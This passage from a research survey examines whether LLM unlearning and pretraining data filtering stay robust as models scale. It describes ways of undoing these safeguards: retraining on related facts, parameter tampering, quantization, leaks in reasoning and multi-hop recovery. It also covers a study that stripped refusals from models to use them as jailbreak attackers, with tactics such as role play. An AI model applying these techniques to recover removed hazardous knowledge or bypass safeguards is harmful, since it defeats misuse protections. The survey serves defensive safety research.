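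Retraining restored most of the unlearned historical dates even after the experimenters strengthened RMU until accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%. In the essay *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger summed up the results by calling current methods "much closer to refusal training than to information removal".

Deeb and Roger got a different result on one dataset, a set of randomly invented birthdays that they had fine-tuned the model on and then unlearned. The birthdays seemed to come back at first, but some names in the dataset appeared twice with different dates. After the researchers corrected this, the recovery rate fell below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods, though it stayed high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods seem to have removed nearly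 everything.

The researchers suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is therefore easy to reverse. If so, popular benchmarks that fine-tune a model on invented facts and then unlearn them make unlearning look more reliable than it is. A reader of Roger's essay offered another explanation, that random birthdays are easy to remove because each is isolated from the model's other knowledge. Roger found this plausible but noted that the exact years of historical events are also quite isolated, and the model recovered those. Results from one dataset are not enough to decide between the two explanations.

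Another reader asked whether the test is too strict. Even if unlearning removed everything about Harry Potter, a little retraining might let the model reconstruct it from the knowledge that remained. Roger replied that if the knowledge is so easy to recover, a malicious user could probably recover it too. The objection also seems weaker for facts such as exact dates, which the remaining knowledge doesn't determine.

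The test can show that information remains but not that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T might never uncover V. Deeb and Roger tried a mild version of this by making a model hide some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test also doesn't work for broad skills such as programming, because nobody can divide them into independent pieces.

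### Who can undo it

Retraining a model requires access to its parameters. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access, and so does anyone who steals a closed one. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service. An ordinary chatbot user can only write prompts, and unlearning has worked better against prompts than against retraining.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods of unlearning WMDP biology from Llama 3 8B against five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's activations or parameters. The table shows some of the scores on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. The last column shows scores on open-ended answers, which test whether the model can still write fluently.

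| Method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Open-ended answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

The best prompt attack never raised a score by more than 14 points. Tampering brought scores back to 57% or more for seven of the eight methods, and fine-tuning could undo the unlearning within 16 steps. The exception was TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, but the text the TAR model produced was often not fluent.

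This experiment is less strict than the test with T and V. Some of the attacks fine-tuned the model on biology papers, including papers from the forget set, and could have taught it some of the answers, though sixteen steps gave it little time to learn them. The prompt attacks were also mostly automated, and Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which people jailbroke RMU by hand after it had resisted many automated attacks.

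### Does a larger model hide more?

These experiments show that unlearning can leave knowledge behind. To learn whether unlearning is a safeguard that depends on a model's ignorance and weakens as models improve, researchers would need to test the same unlearning method on models of different sizes.

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four models from scratch, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters. The training text was 10,000 invented biographies, with details such as each person's birthday, university and employer, plus questions about half of the people. The models also learnt to answer about 80% of the questions about the other half, for whom they had seen only biographies.

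The researchers then made the models unlearn some of the answers. To test them, they first asked direct questions, such as which company Natalie Schneider worked for. They then gave the models the start of a biography and checked whether they completed it correctly. The unlearning had used only questions, so the second test showed whether its effect extended to the text from which the models had learnt the facts.

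After gradient ascent, the smallest model scored below 20% on the targeted questions but could still complete many of the biographies. Larger models lost more of the answers and retained more of the biographies. Training a model to say "I don't know" barely affected its ability to complete the biographies, and accuracy never fell below 98%.

The largest of these models has less than a thirtieth of the parameters of Llama 3 8B and about 1/3,200 of those of Mistral Large 3. The two larger models also had a lower learning rate and a heavier retain loss during unlearning, because those settings worked best for them. Gentler unlearning might by itself leave more of the biographies intact, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of size.

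Krishnan and colleagues also found that facts seen often in training are harder to unlearn. Biographies that appeared ten times as often survived unlearning better at every model size. The same was true of real facts in OLMo-7B, a model with public training data. France and Paris appear near each other in those data about 18 million times, and Aruba and its capital Oranjestad about 44,000 times. When unlearning did stop the model from naming the most familiar capitals, the model could still judge almost perfectly whether a proposed answer was true.

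A later experiment on larger models seems to point the other way, suggesting that unlearning works somewhat better on bigger models. Di Gennaro and colleagues tested two unlearning methods across Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Before unlearning, larger models had memorised more of the target text. Afterwards, models of all sizes reproduced similarly small amounts of it, whether asked for the exact words or asked paraphrased questions, and the larger ones kept more of their general usefulness.

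The two results are compatible, because Di Gennaro and colleagues measured what the models wrote and did not try to recover any knowledge that might remain. Their models had also learnt the target text in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results on birthdays suggest that such knowledge is easier to remove. The test with T and V would give a clearer answer if it were run on facts from pretraining, across one family of models, with equally thorough unlearning at each size. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that experiments rarely use models with more than 10 billion parameters. The next section covers research comparing RMU with pretraining data filtering at several model sizes.

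### What a reasoning model writes before it answers

Better models also tend to reason at length before they answer, and unlearning may not remove the targeted knowledge from that reasoning. Wang and colleagues applied RMU to two open-weight reasoning models from DeepSeek, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, again using a forget set from WMDP. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to check whether each piece of reasoning revealed anything relevant. A leak could be a useful fact, the correct elimination of a wrong option, or support for the right answer.

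| Model and method | Correct final answers | Reasoning that leaked | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, original | 61.8% | 72.5% | 86.0% |
| 8 billion, RMU | 30.7% | 19.7% | 86.4% |
| 8 billion, R²MU | 30.9% | 1.0% | 84.2% |
| 14 billion, original | 75.7% | 86.5% | 93.8% |
| 14 billion, RMU | 30.6% | 31.2% | 72.9% |
| 14 billion, R²MU | 30.7% | 0% | 91.0% |

After RMU, both models answered little better than chance, so the unlearning would have appeared successful in a test of final answers. But the larger model's reasoning leaked knowledge that RMU was meant to remove in nearly a third of cases. In some, the model wrote clues to the right answer and then gave a wrong one. A company can hide the reasoning from its users, but the leaks show that RMU had not removed the knowledge.

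The larger model leaked more, but it also knew more to begin with, and the two models come from different families (one builds on Llama and the other on Qwen). Comparing them is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size. Leaks also vary in seriousness, since the count includes any added knowledge relevant to the question, even if it isn't enough to answer it.

Suppressing the models' reasoning did little to prevent leaks. Wang and colleagues forced each reply to begin with an empty reasoning section, and separately trained the models to avoid words such as "wait", which often signal a change of mind. Neither method brought the leak rate below 18% for the smaller model or 27% for the larger one.

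Wang and colleagues' own method, R²MU, extends RMU's scrambling to samples of the model's reasoning about the forget set. An early version stopped nearly all the leaks but also reduced the smaller model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, to zero. The final version added worked mathematics problems to the material the model should retain, which restored most of the loss. Wang and colleagues did not test whether retraining the models would bring the knowledge back, so R²MU may still only hide it, though more thoroughly.

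### Getting a fact back through its neighbours

A model may be able to use a fact that it will not state. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* with questions that require several steps. In one example, the target fact is that a man named Louis Joseph was a citizen of France. The indirect question is on which continent he held citizenship, with no mention of France. To answer it, a model would normally recall the country first.

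This question follows a simple chain. The benchmark also includes five other patterns, such as reaching an answer by eliminating the alternatives, or reasoning backwards from a consequence that turns out to be false. The researchers tried six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B and on Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They scored forgetting as follows:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

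A score of 100% means that the model no longer answers any of the questions correctly. These are some of the results for Llama:

| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| RMU | 22.0% | 33.0% | 81.3% | 10.6% |

A method that looks strong on direct questions can be weak on others. NPO suppressed most of the direct answers but only about a quarter of those that required reasoning backwards. The pattern also differs between methods, so results on one indirect question may not hold for the others.

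Some of the apparent leaks could come from guessing, since the answer to an indirect question may be easier to guess than the answer to a direct one. A model that has truly forgotten Louis Joseph's country might still pick Europe because of the name. Language models also wrote and checked the questions, which may have introduced errors.

Qian and colleagues then took the questions that each model had stopped answering and tried to recover the answers without supplying any new information. They sampled answers at random instead of taking the most likely one, repeated the key words of the question, or rounded the model's parameters to a lower precision. They recovered answers to indirect questions more often than answers to direct ones in 40 of the 54 combinations of model, method and attack.

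After unlearning by gradient ascent, rounding the parameters restored between 78% and 86% of the direct answers on the three models. A method designed not to disturb the rest of the model changes each parameter only slightly, so rounding can erase many of the changes. People routinely round parameters to run a model on cheaper hardware, so a user could undo the unlearning without meaning to.

Model size had no consistent effect on forgetting. Between the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, forgetting on direct questions fell from 29% to 18% with gradient ascent but rose from 18% to 51% with RMU. No method combined thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery and intact general ability. On Llama, the method that produced the most thorough forgetting also halved the model's score on a reasoning test.

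Even if a method deleted a fact completely, a capable model might work it out again by reasoning from what remains. In that respect, even perfect unlearning would depend on the model's ignorance. Roger's essay separates information that is very hard to rediscover from information that a model could probably reconstruct given enough time to think. Roger expects that there will be more abilities that nobody can reliably remove as AI grows more powerful.

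### How much of the recovery is real?

Most of the evidence that knowledge comes back rests on multiple-choice scores. These can rise for reasons other than recovered knowledge.

In one small experiment, the experimenter edited the activations of six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B to try to restore their knowledge of WMDP biology, then looked at what the models wrote. The experimenter compared the average activations of the original and unlearned models on the forget set and removed the direction in which they differed. This raised the accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU from 28% to 54%, compared with 73% for the original model.

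The experimenter then had the models explain a sample of the answers that had changed. For RMU, only 40% of the explanations supported the correct answer. Another 23% did not support the option the model had picked, and 37% contradicted it or made no sense. For a variant of RMU, 47% of the explanations looked genuine. All of these answers would have counted as recovered knowledge if the experimenter had measured only accuracy.

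Unlearning had damaged the models' writing in general, so those percentages need a baseline. On questions the models answered correctly both before and after unlearning, only 60% to 63% of the explanations looked genuine. The recovered answers were about two-thirds to four-fifths as likely to be genuine as the answers the models had never lost. The samples were small, so these ratios are rough.

After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model treated with gradient ascent and a retain loss scored 54% on biology, up from 26%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also rose from 25% to 55%, so the unlearning had apparently broken the whole model and the fine-tuning had repaired it. But the RMU model's biology score rose from 28% to 70% while its MMLU score fell slightly. School mathematics does not teach virology, so much of that biology knowledge had probably stayed in the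 model.

These findings cast more doubt on the exact figures than on the conclusion. Deeb and Roger's 88% also comes from multiple-choice questions, and the model might be unable to explain some of the answers it got right. For misuse, explaining an answer matters more than choosing the right option, because an attacker needs a usable procedure.

### Methods that try to survive retraining

Several newer methods are designed to make unlearning last. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) uses sharpness-aware minimization, which trains the model so that small changes to its parameters do not undo the unlearning. This made every unlearning method in its comparison more resistant to relearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that designs of this kind usually help. It also found that a model's resistance to retraining on the forgotten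 subject can differ greatly from its resistance to fine-tuning on something unrelated, so a developer has to test both.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why ordinary unlearning is so easy to reverse. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along the rest. Unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions. Because T and V share those directions, retraining on T reverses the change for V too. Their approximate formula is:

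share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−k × variance × steps)

Here k is a constant, variance is how much the activations vary along a direction, and steps is the amount of retraining. If some retraining reverses 90% of the change along a dominant direction, the same retraining would reverse only about 2% of the change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method therefore subtracts the dominant directions before calculating the forget loss, so that unlearning acts mainly on the minor ones. They tested it with T and V on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows results for the cyberattack part of WMDP, on which the original model scored 57.6%. CIR is an earlier technique that filters the dominant directions out of each training update, and MLP breaking is another way of disrupting activations.

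| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on T | MMLU (originally 65.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + new method | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + new method | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The best combination scored only a few points above chance after retraining, with almost no loss of general knowledge. It did about as well on biology (26.4% accuracy after retraining) and historical dates (30.9%). This is much better than the methods Deeb and Roger tested, and the knowledge came from pretraining, which is the harder case.

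However, much of the gain came from CIR. Adding the new method to plain RMU hardly changed the result. Xiao and colleagues also found that sharpness-aware minimization helped only inconsistently, which weakens the earlier claims for it.

The main comparison covers retraining, with jailbreaks and rounding left to later work. The experiment was repeated on two other models, but all three have between 8 and 9 billion parameters, so it is not yet known whether the resistance holds in larger models.

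Earlier methods also looked resistant until someone attacked them harder. Deeb and Roger broke one, RepNoise, by trying a wider range of training settings. TAR was vulnerable to a common, low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added parameters. If a developer finds removal too hard, Roger's essay suggests filtering the information out of the pretraining data, though it warns that a large model might still guess what was filtered out.

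## Does it work better never to teach the knowledge?

Pretraining data filtering removes chosen material before training starts, so the model never learns from it. Someone who retrains a filtered model has to teach it the subject, which should take more text and computing power than retraining an unlearned model, because unlearning can often be undone by reversing a small change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar case for filtering.

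Filtering training data provides the best evidence that models don't always become less ignorant as they improve. In several studies that trained models of different sizes, the gap between models trained on filtered data and ordinary ones widened as the models grew, though not on every measure.

### Training a model without the biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They wanted the models to lack the knowledge that the WMDP biology questions test, which stands in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

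1. A blocklist of technical terms, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 biology documents. Any document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. About 92% of the documents passed in this way.
2. A classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 examples. It read the remaining documents and judged whether they really dealt with the unwanted subject.

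The blocklist needs little computation, but it cannot distinguish a dangerous paper from a harmless one that uses the same words. The classifier makes that distinction, and it used less than 1% as much computation as training the model because it processed so few documents.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used the classifier only for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, when developers use more specialised text. In both cases the researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little.

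They also had to repair the test, because a model could score 46% on the original questions by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format, they showed the model no options and compared the probabilities it gave to each possible answer. Filtered models scored at about chance in this format, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

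The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of biology text that the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack far better than models with safeguards added after training. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, often fewer. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered knowledge.

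O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. Finding that text may be harder. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material, which would presumably be harder to assemble.

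### Giving the model the missing text

Filtering keeps a fact out of the model's parameters, but it does not stop the model from reading the fact in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The closed-book version gave the model only the question, while the open-book version also included the abstract. Filtered models did well on the open-book version.

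The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the result shows that filtered models can read about biology, but not that they could combine twenty papers into a working procedure. But reading and combining are general skills, which developers try to improve in every new model. Filtering lowers c, the quality of the answer, in the product d × (1 − r) × c. Supplying the missing text raises c again, and should raise it more for a model that reads better.

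In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that even a perfect unlearning method leaves a model that can behave as if it knew the material once someone puts it in the prompt. They conclude that developers will also need to filter content while people use the model. Their argument applies equally to a model that never saw the material.

A model with search tools can fetch the text missing from its training data without the user's help. O'Brien and colleagues note that the user could have run the same search, so the model may add little. This argument is strongest for a single fact and weaker when the useful information is scattered across many technical papers that the user could find but not understand.

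Circuit breaking can close part of this gap. Like RMU, it fine-tunes the model to keep its activations on ordinary text unchanged and to disrupt them on text about the forbidden subject. It makes the disrupted activations orthogonal to the original ones (their dot product is zero), whereas RMU pushes them towards noise. This happens whenever the model processes such text, including text in the prompt.

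Models with circuit breaking mostly failed the open-book questions, even though the text they were given contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also helped against prompts that contained 16 sample questions with answers, and against direct tampering with the activations. On its own, however, circuit breaking soon stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text. The two methods therefore complement each other, since filtering resists retraining and circuit breaking makes supplied text harder to use.

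The combination still failed when the researchers first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstracts, as did every other defence they tried. The attack requires access to the parameters, so it mainly threatens open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences but advises developers not to rely on it alone, partly because it does not stop a model from using information from a search tool.

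O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen filtering by teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the removed papers to include errors, then added the rewritten papers to the training data. This slowed relearning slightly at best, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to guess better.

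### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, because models can learn from small fragments of text. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French even though its developers had trained it on English documents, because a few of those documents quoted French phrases.

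The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. This let them work with small models, which know too little about weapons for filtering out that knowledge to make a measurable difference. Medical words were spread widely through the training text, and only about 23% of documents contained none. About half the tokens in the documents that a document filter would have discarded were not medical.

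The researchers first labeled medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features that people can often interpret, such as references to health. They then trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier used the text on both sides of each token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.

They then compared two ways of filtering tokens. Masking lets the model read the medical tokens as context but never trains it to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees it. Both methods did less damage to biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

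The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions after filtering. When the researchers asked for a written answer on how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one of them, trained with masking, listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

### What grows as the models grow

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how far filtering set each one back. They used the loss on medical text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The measure, effective-compute slowdown, is:

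slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model ÷ compute an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss

Suppose an ordinary model's loss on medical text equals compute^(−0.10) and a filtered model's equals compute^(−0.05). These exponents are invented, but Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models' loss on medical text fell more slowly as compute increased.

| Compute spent on the filtered model | Its loss | Compute an ordinary model needs for that loss | Slowdown |
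|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 10 | 10× |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 100 | 100× |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 1,000× |

For the largest real models, token removal caused a slowdown of over 7,000× and document filtering caused one of about 30×. A model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. The 7,000× figure is probably rough. If training compute grows with the square of model size, as it does under the training recipe used, the compute for these models spans a factor of only about 900, so the comparison presumably relies on extending the trend below the smallest model.

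The slowdown can grow even while the filtered model gets better at medicine. In the invented example, its loss falls from 0.79 to 0.50. Filtering "gets stronger with scale" only in the sense that the filtered model falls further behind an ordinary one.

Later work found the same widening gap in larger models and other subjects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters without papers on cybersecurity or nuclear physics and without code in Lisp, which stood in for private code. Larger models lagged further on those subjects but kept up on the rest.

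Roland and colleagues suggest a reason. A small model improves on any text mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do without the removed documents. As models grow, more of the improvement comes from specialised knowledge, which the remaining text does not supply. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and have not checked whether the trend continues in the far larger models that leading companies sell.

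Maiwald and colleagues measured how much filtered models still improve with size. They worked with protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text, and removed all viral proteins from the filtered models' training data. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effects, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory results. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation with laboratory results for viral proteins rose by 0.196 for ordinary models and by 0.071 for filtered models. On other proteins, the two improved equally.

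Increasing the filtered model's size therefore improved its performance on viruses by about a third as much as it improved an ordinary model's, though the uncertainty is large (between 13% and 60%). The filtered model fell further behind the ordinary model as both grew, but it still slowly became more capable. For misuse, its absolute ability matters most, because a user with a dangerous question cares whether the answer works, not how much better another model's answer would have been.

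### How much retraining undoes the filter?

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical papers until their loss matched an ordinary model's. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as the unlearning method RMU, masking took three times as many, and removal took 13 times as many. The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text, but it fell sharply after a few steps.

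In larger models, undoing each method took less retraining as a share of the original training. RMU weakened fastest, so its disadvantage grew with model size.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ran a similar test and added their own method. Filtering doesn't train a model in how to behave on the missing subject, so they also used some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on medical text, which pushed the model to predict that text worse. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an ordinary model of the same size.

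| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With DETER, the largest model needed about 20 times as much retraining as with document filtering alone, and the advantage grew with size. Gradient ascent often wrecks a finished model, but here the damage to other subjects was limited. (For the largest model, Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression and removed more tokens in the token-filtering comparison, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.)

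With document filtering alone, model size made less difference. Before any retraining, the gap in loss on medical questions between filtered and ordinary models was about the same at every size, whereas the gaps in the other studies widened. Whether larger models made the filtering easier or harder to undo depends on how the retraining is measured. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of tokens needed fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10 million, but the computation rose about sevenfold because larger models use more computation per token. As a share of pretraining, which used about 20 tokens per parameter, the retraining fell from roughly 0.006% to 0.0005%. An attacker would care about the computation if medical text were plentiful and about the number of tokens if it were scarce.

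All these amounts are tiny compared with the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, but the two studies set different targets. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model predicted medical papers as well as an ordinary model of its size. The ordinary models had trained on educational web pages, not on a collection of medical papers, so some of the quick gain probably came from learning how a medical paper is written. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, which is closer to what an attacker wants.

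Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models took more computation and more tokens to retrain. They learnt faster from each step, but filtering had left them further behind. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral proteins still cost less than $80 in computing time. Viral sequences are mostly public, so a shortage of training data, which might slow an attacker retraining a language model, offers little protection here. Retraining also made another of their models slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, but an attacker interested in viruses would probably accept that.

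Attackers may not need the removed data to recover part of the ability. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, and it closed 63% of its original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations. An ordinary model given the same fine-tuning also improved and stayed ahead. But the filtered model improved on viruses without training on any, so it could learn some of what it lacked from other proteins.

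### Can a model refuse questions about a subject it never studied?

Filtering might make it harder to train a model to refuse dangerous questions. A developer who removes dangerous biology from the training data still wants the model to decline questions about it instead of making up an answer, but a model that knows nothing about the subject might not recognise those questions.

Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model made with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as an ordinary model given the same refusal training, and it did not refuse noticeably more ordinary questions. The model made with document filtering learnt the distinction badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

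The researchers suspect that the model trained with token removal was separating words it had trained on from words it had not. That is easier than judging harm, but it has a drawback. Smaller models trained with token filtering could tell medical text from other text but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but not to answer questions about headaches while refusing those about viruses. The refusal works because the subject is unfamiliar, so developers would need to retest it if anyone later taught the model medicine.

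These results concern knowledge and may not carry over to behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, and some researchers argue that a model needs exposure to toxic text to avoid producing it.

### Working out what the filter removed

A filter can remove every statement of a fact and still leave clues to it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can combine such clues during training to infer the fact. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about places with meaningless names, such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or direction from one of these places to a real city at least 2,000 kilometres away, but none identified City 50337 as Paris.

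When the researchers then asked which city it was, without showing the model any of the distances or letting it reason in writing, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions that depended on which city it was, such as what people eat there. In other experiments, models worked out a simple mathematical function from examples of its inputs and outputs, or used a long series of single coin tosses to work out whether the coin was biased.

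GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. This suggests that stronger models are better at recovering missing facts, though the two models may differ in design and fine-tuning method as well as size. On three of the tasks, GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at stating the underlying fact but no better at the exercise it was trained on.

Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could recover dangerous knowledge in this way. Their datasets were full of clues to a few simple facts, whereas real training data would bury the clues among unrelated documents. Even with this advantage, the models were unreliable and often failed on more complicated functions.

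Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found a much simpler inference that models could not make. They taught Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, facts about invented people. For example, the model might learn one person's year of birth and that a second person was born in the same year. They then asked it when the second person was born. It was right 5% of the time, no better than guessing among the 20 possible years. With both facts in the prompt, it was right every time.

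This experiment separates a missing fact from a missing ability to reason. Hu and colleagues had checked that Llama 2 could answer questions about both facts, so it had learnt them. It could also make the inference when given the facts together, but it could not retrieve them from its parameters and combine them unprompted. Training it on examples of the inference did not help much. Training it to write out the relevant facts first helped it compare two people's birth years, but not when it had to recall which people shared a birth year.

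The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Treutlein and colleagues gave the model thousands of clues to the same hidden fact, and training could adjust the parameters a little with each one. Hu and colleagues asked the model to link two separate facts that it never had to connect during training. Clues to a dangerous procedure could take either form.

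A filtered model has the opposite weakness from Hu and colleagues' model. It lacks the facts, but filtering doesn't seem to impair its reasoning, as the open-book test shows. Better reasoning helps a filtered model make more use of text in a prompt, find the right text with a search tool, or derive a missing fact from related ones that the filter left in. Current models reason far better than those of 2024, so the failures Hu and colleagues found are weak evidence about what a filtered model could work out today.

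Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that as models grow, filtering works better up to some size and then worse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip through the filter, or from a handful of examples in a prompt. But they point out that a model that has to work out the subject as it goes would write a good deal about it in its reasoning, which would give a monitor more to detect.

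### What slips through, and what developers say they remove

No filter catches everything. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's labels, even a slight increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks remotely medical, but the model then loses more of the knowledge it should keep. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training.

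Roland and colleagues tested a harsher case, in which half the training data had no labels and the filter let all the unlabelled text through. The filter achieved very little. On the subjects it was meant to remove, the filtered models did as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. The researchers' own method worked better, reducing that figure to 60%. It trains a separate module of the network for each sensitive subject, which the developer can later switch off. Some of what the model learns from unlabelled text apparently ends up in the same module.

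Labelling may also become harder as models improve. Rathi and Radford identified medical text using models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company training the most capable model has no stronger model to label its data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that researchers do not yet know which training documents produce which abilities. A filter removes text about a subject, which may not be the same text that teaches a model the subject.

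According to Rathi and Radford, most leading AI companies do at least basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what several developers had published by 2025 and found that none explained precisely what it had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result. Developers of biological models have been more specific. Maiwald and colleagues report that Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

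Secrecy about filtering has another drawback, because filtering works on any subject. *Position* (2026) warns that methods built for safety can also be used for censorship. A developer can use a word list to remove a historical event from the training data, or a classifier to remove a viewpoint. If filtering resists retraining as well as these experiments suggest, users would also find it hard to restore the missing history.

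## Does every such safeguard weaken as models grow, and how can that be tested?

As models improve, they become easier to misuse in some ways and harder in others. Jailbreaks reduce the abilities of strong models less than those of weak ones, but filtered models fall further behind ordinary ones as both grow. Each of these findings concerns one safeguard. Several studies have compared many models to find out whether more capable ones are generally easier or harder to jailbreak. Their results differ, partly because they held different things constant.

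### Attackers and targets of different ability

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models to red-team other language models, which means attacking them on purpose to find their weaknesses. They tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets, with 29 models as targets. Each attacker had about 25 attempts to jailbreak its target on each of 50 harmful requests. The attackers used tactics that people also use, such as role play, emotional appeals and spreading a request over several messages.

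Most models refuse to help jailbreak another model, so the researchers first removed the refusals of 22 open-weight models by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

More capable models were better attackers and also harder targets. What mattered was the gap between the two, which the researchers calculated from log-odds. The log-odds of a proportion p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Their median fit across the targets was:

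gap = log-odds of the attacker's score − log-odds of the target's score

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

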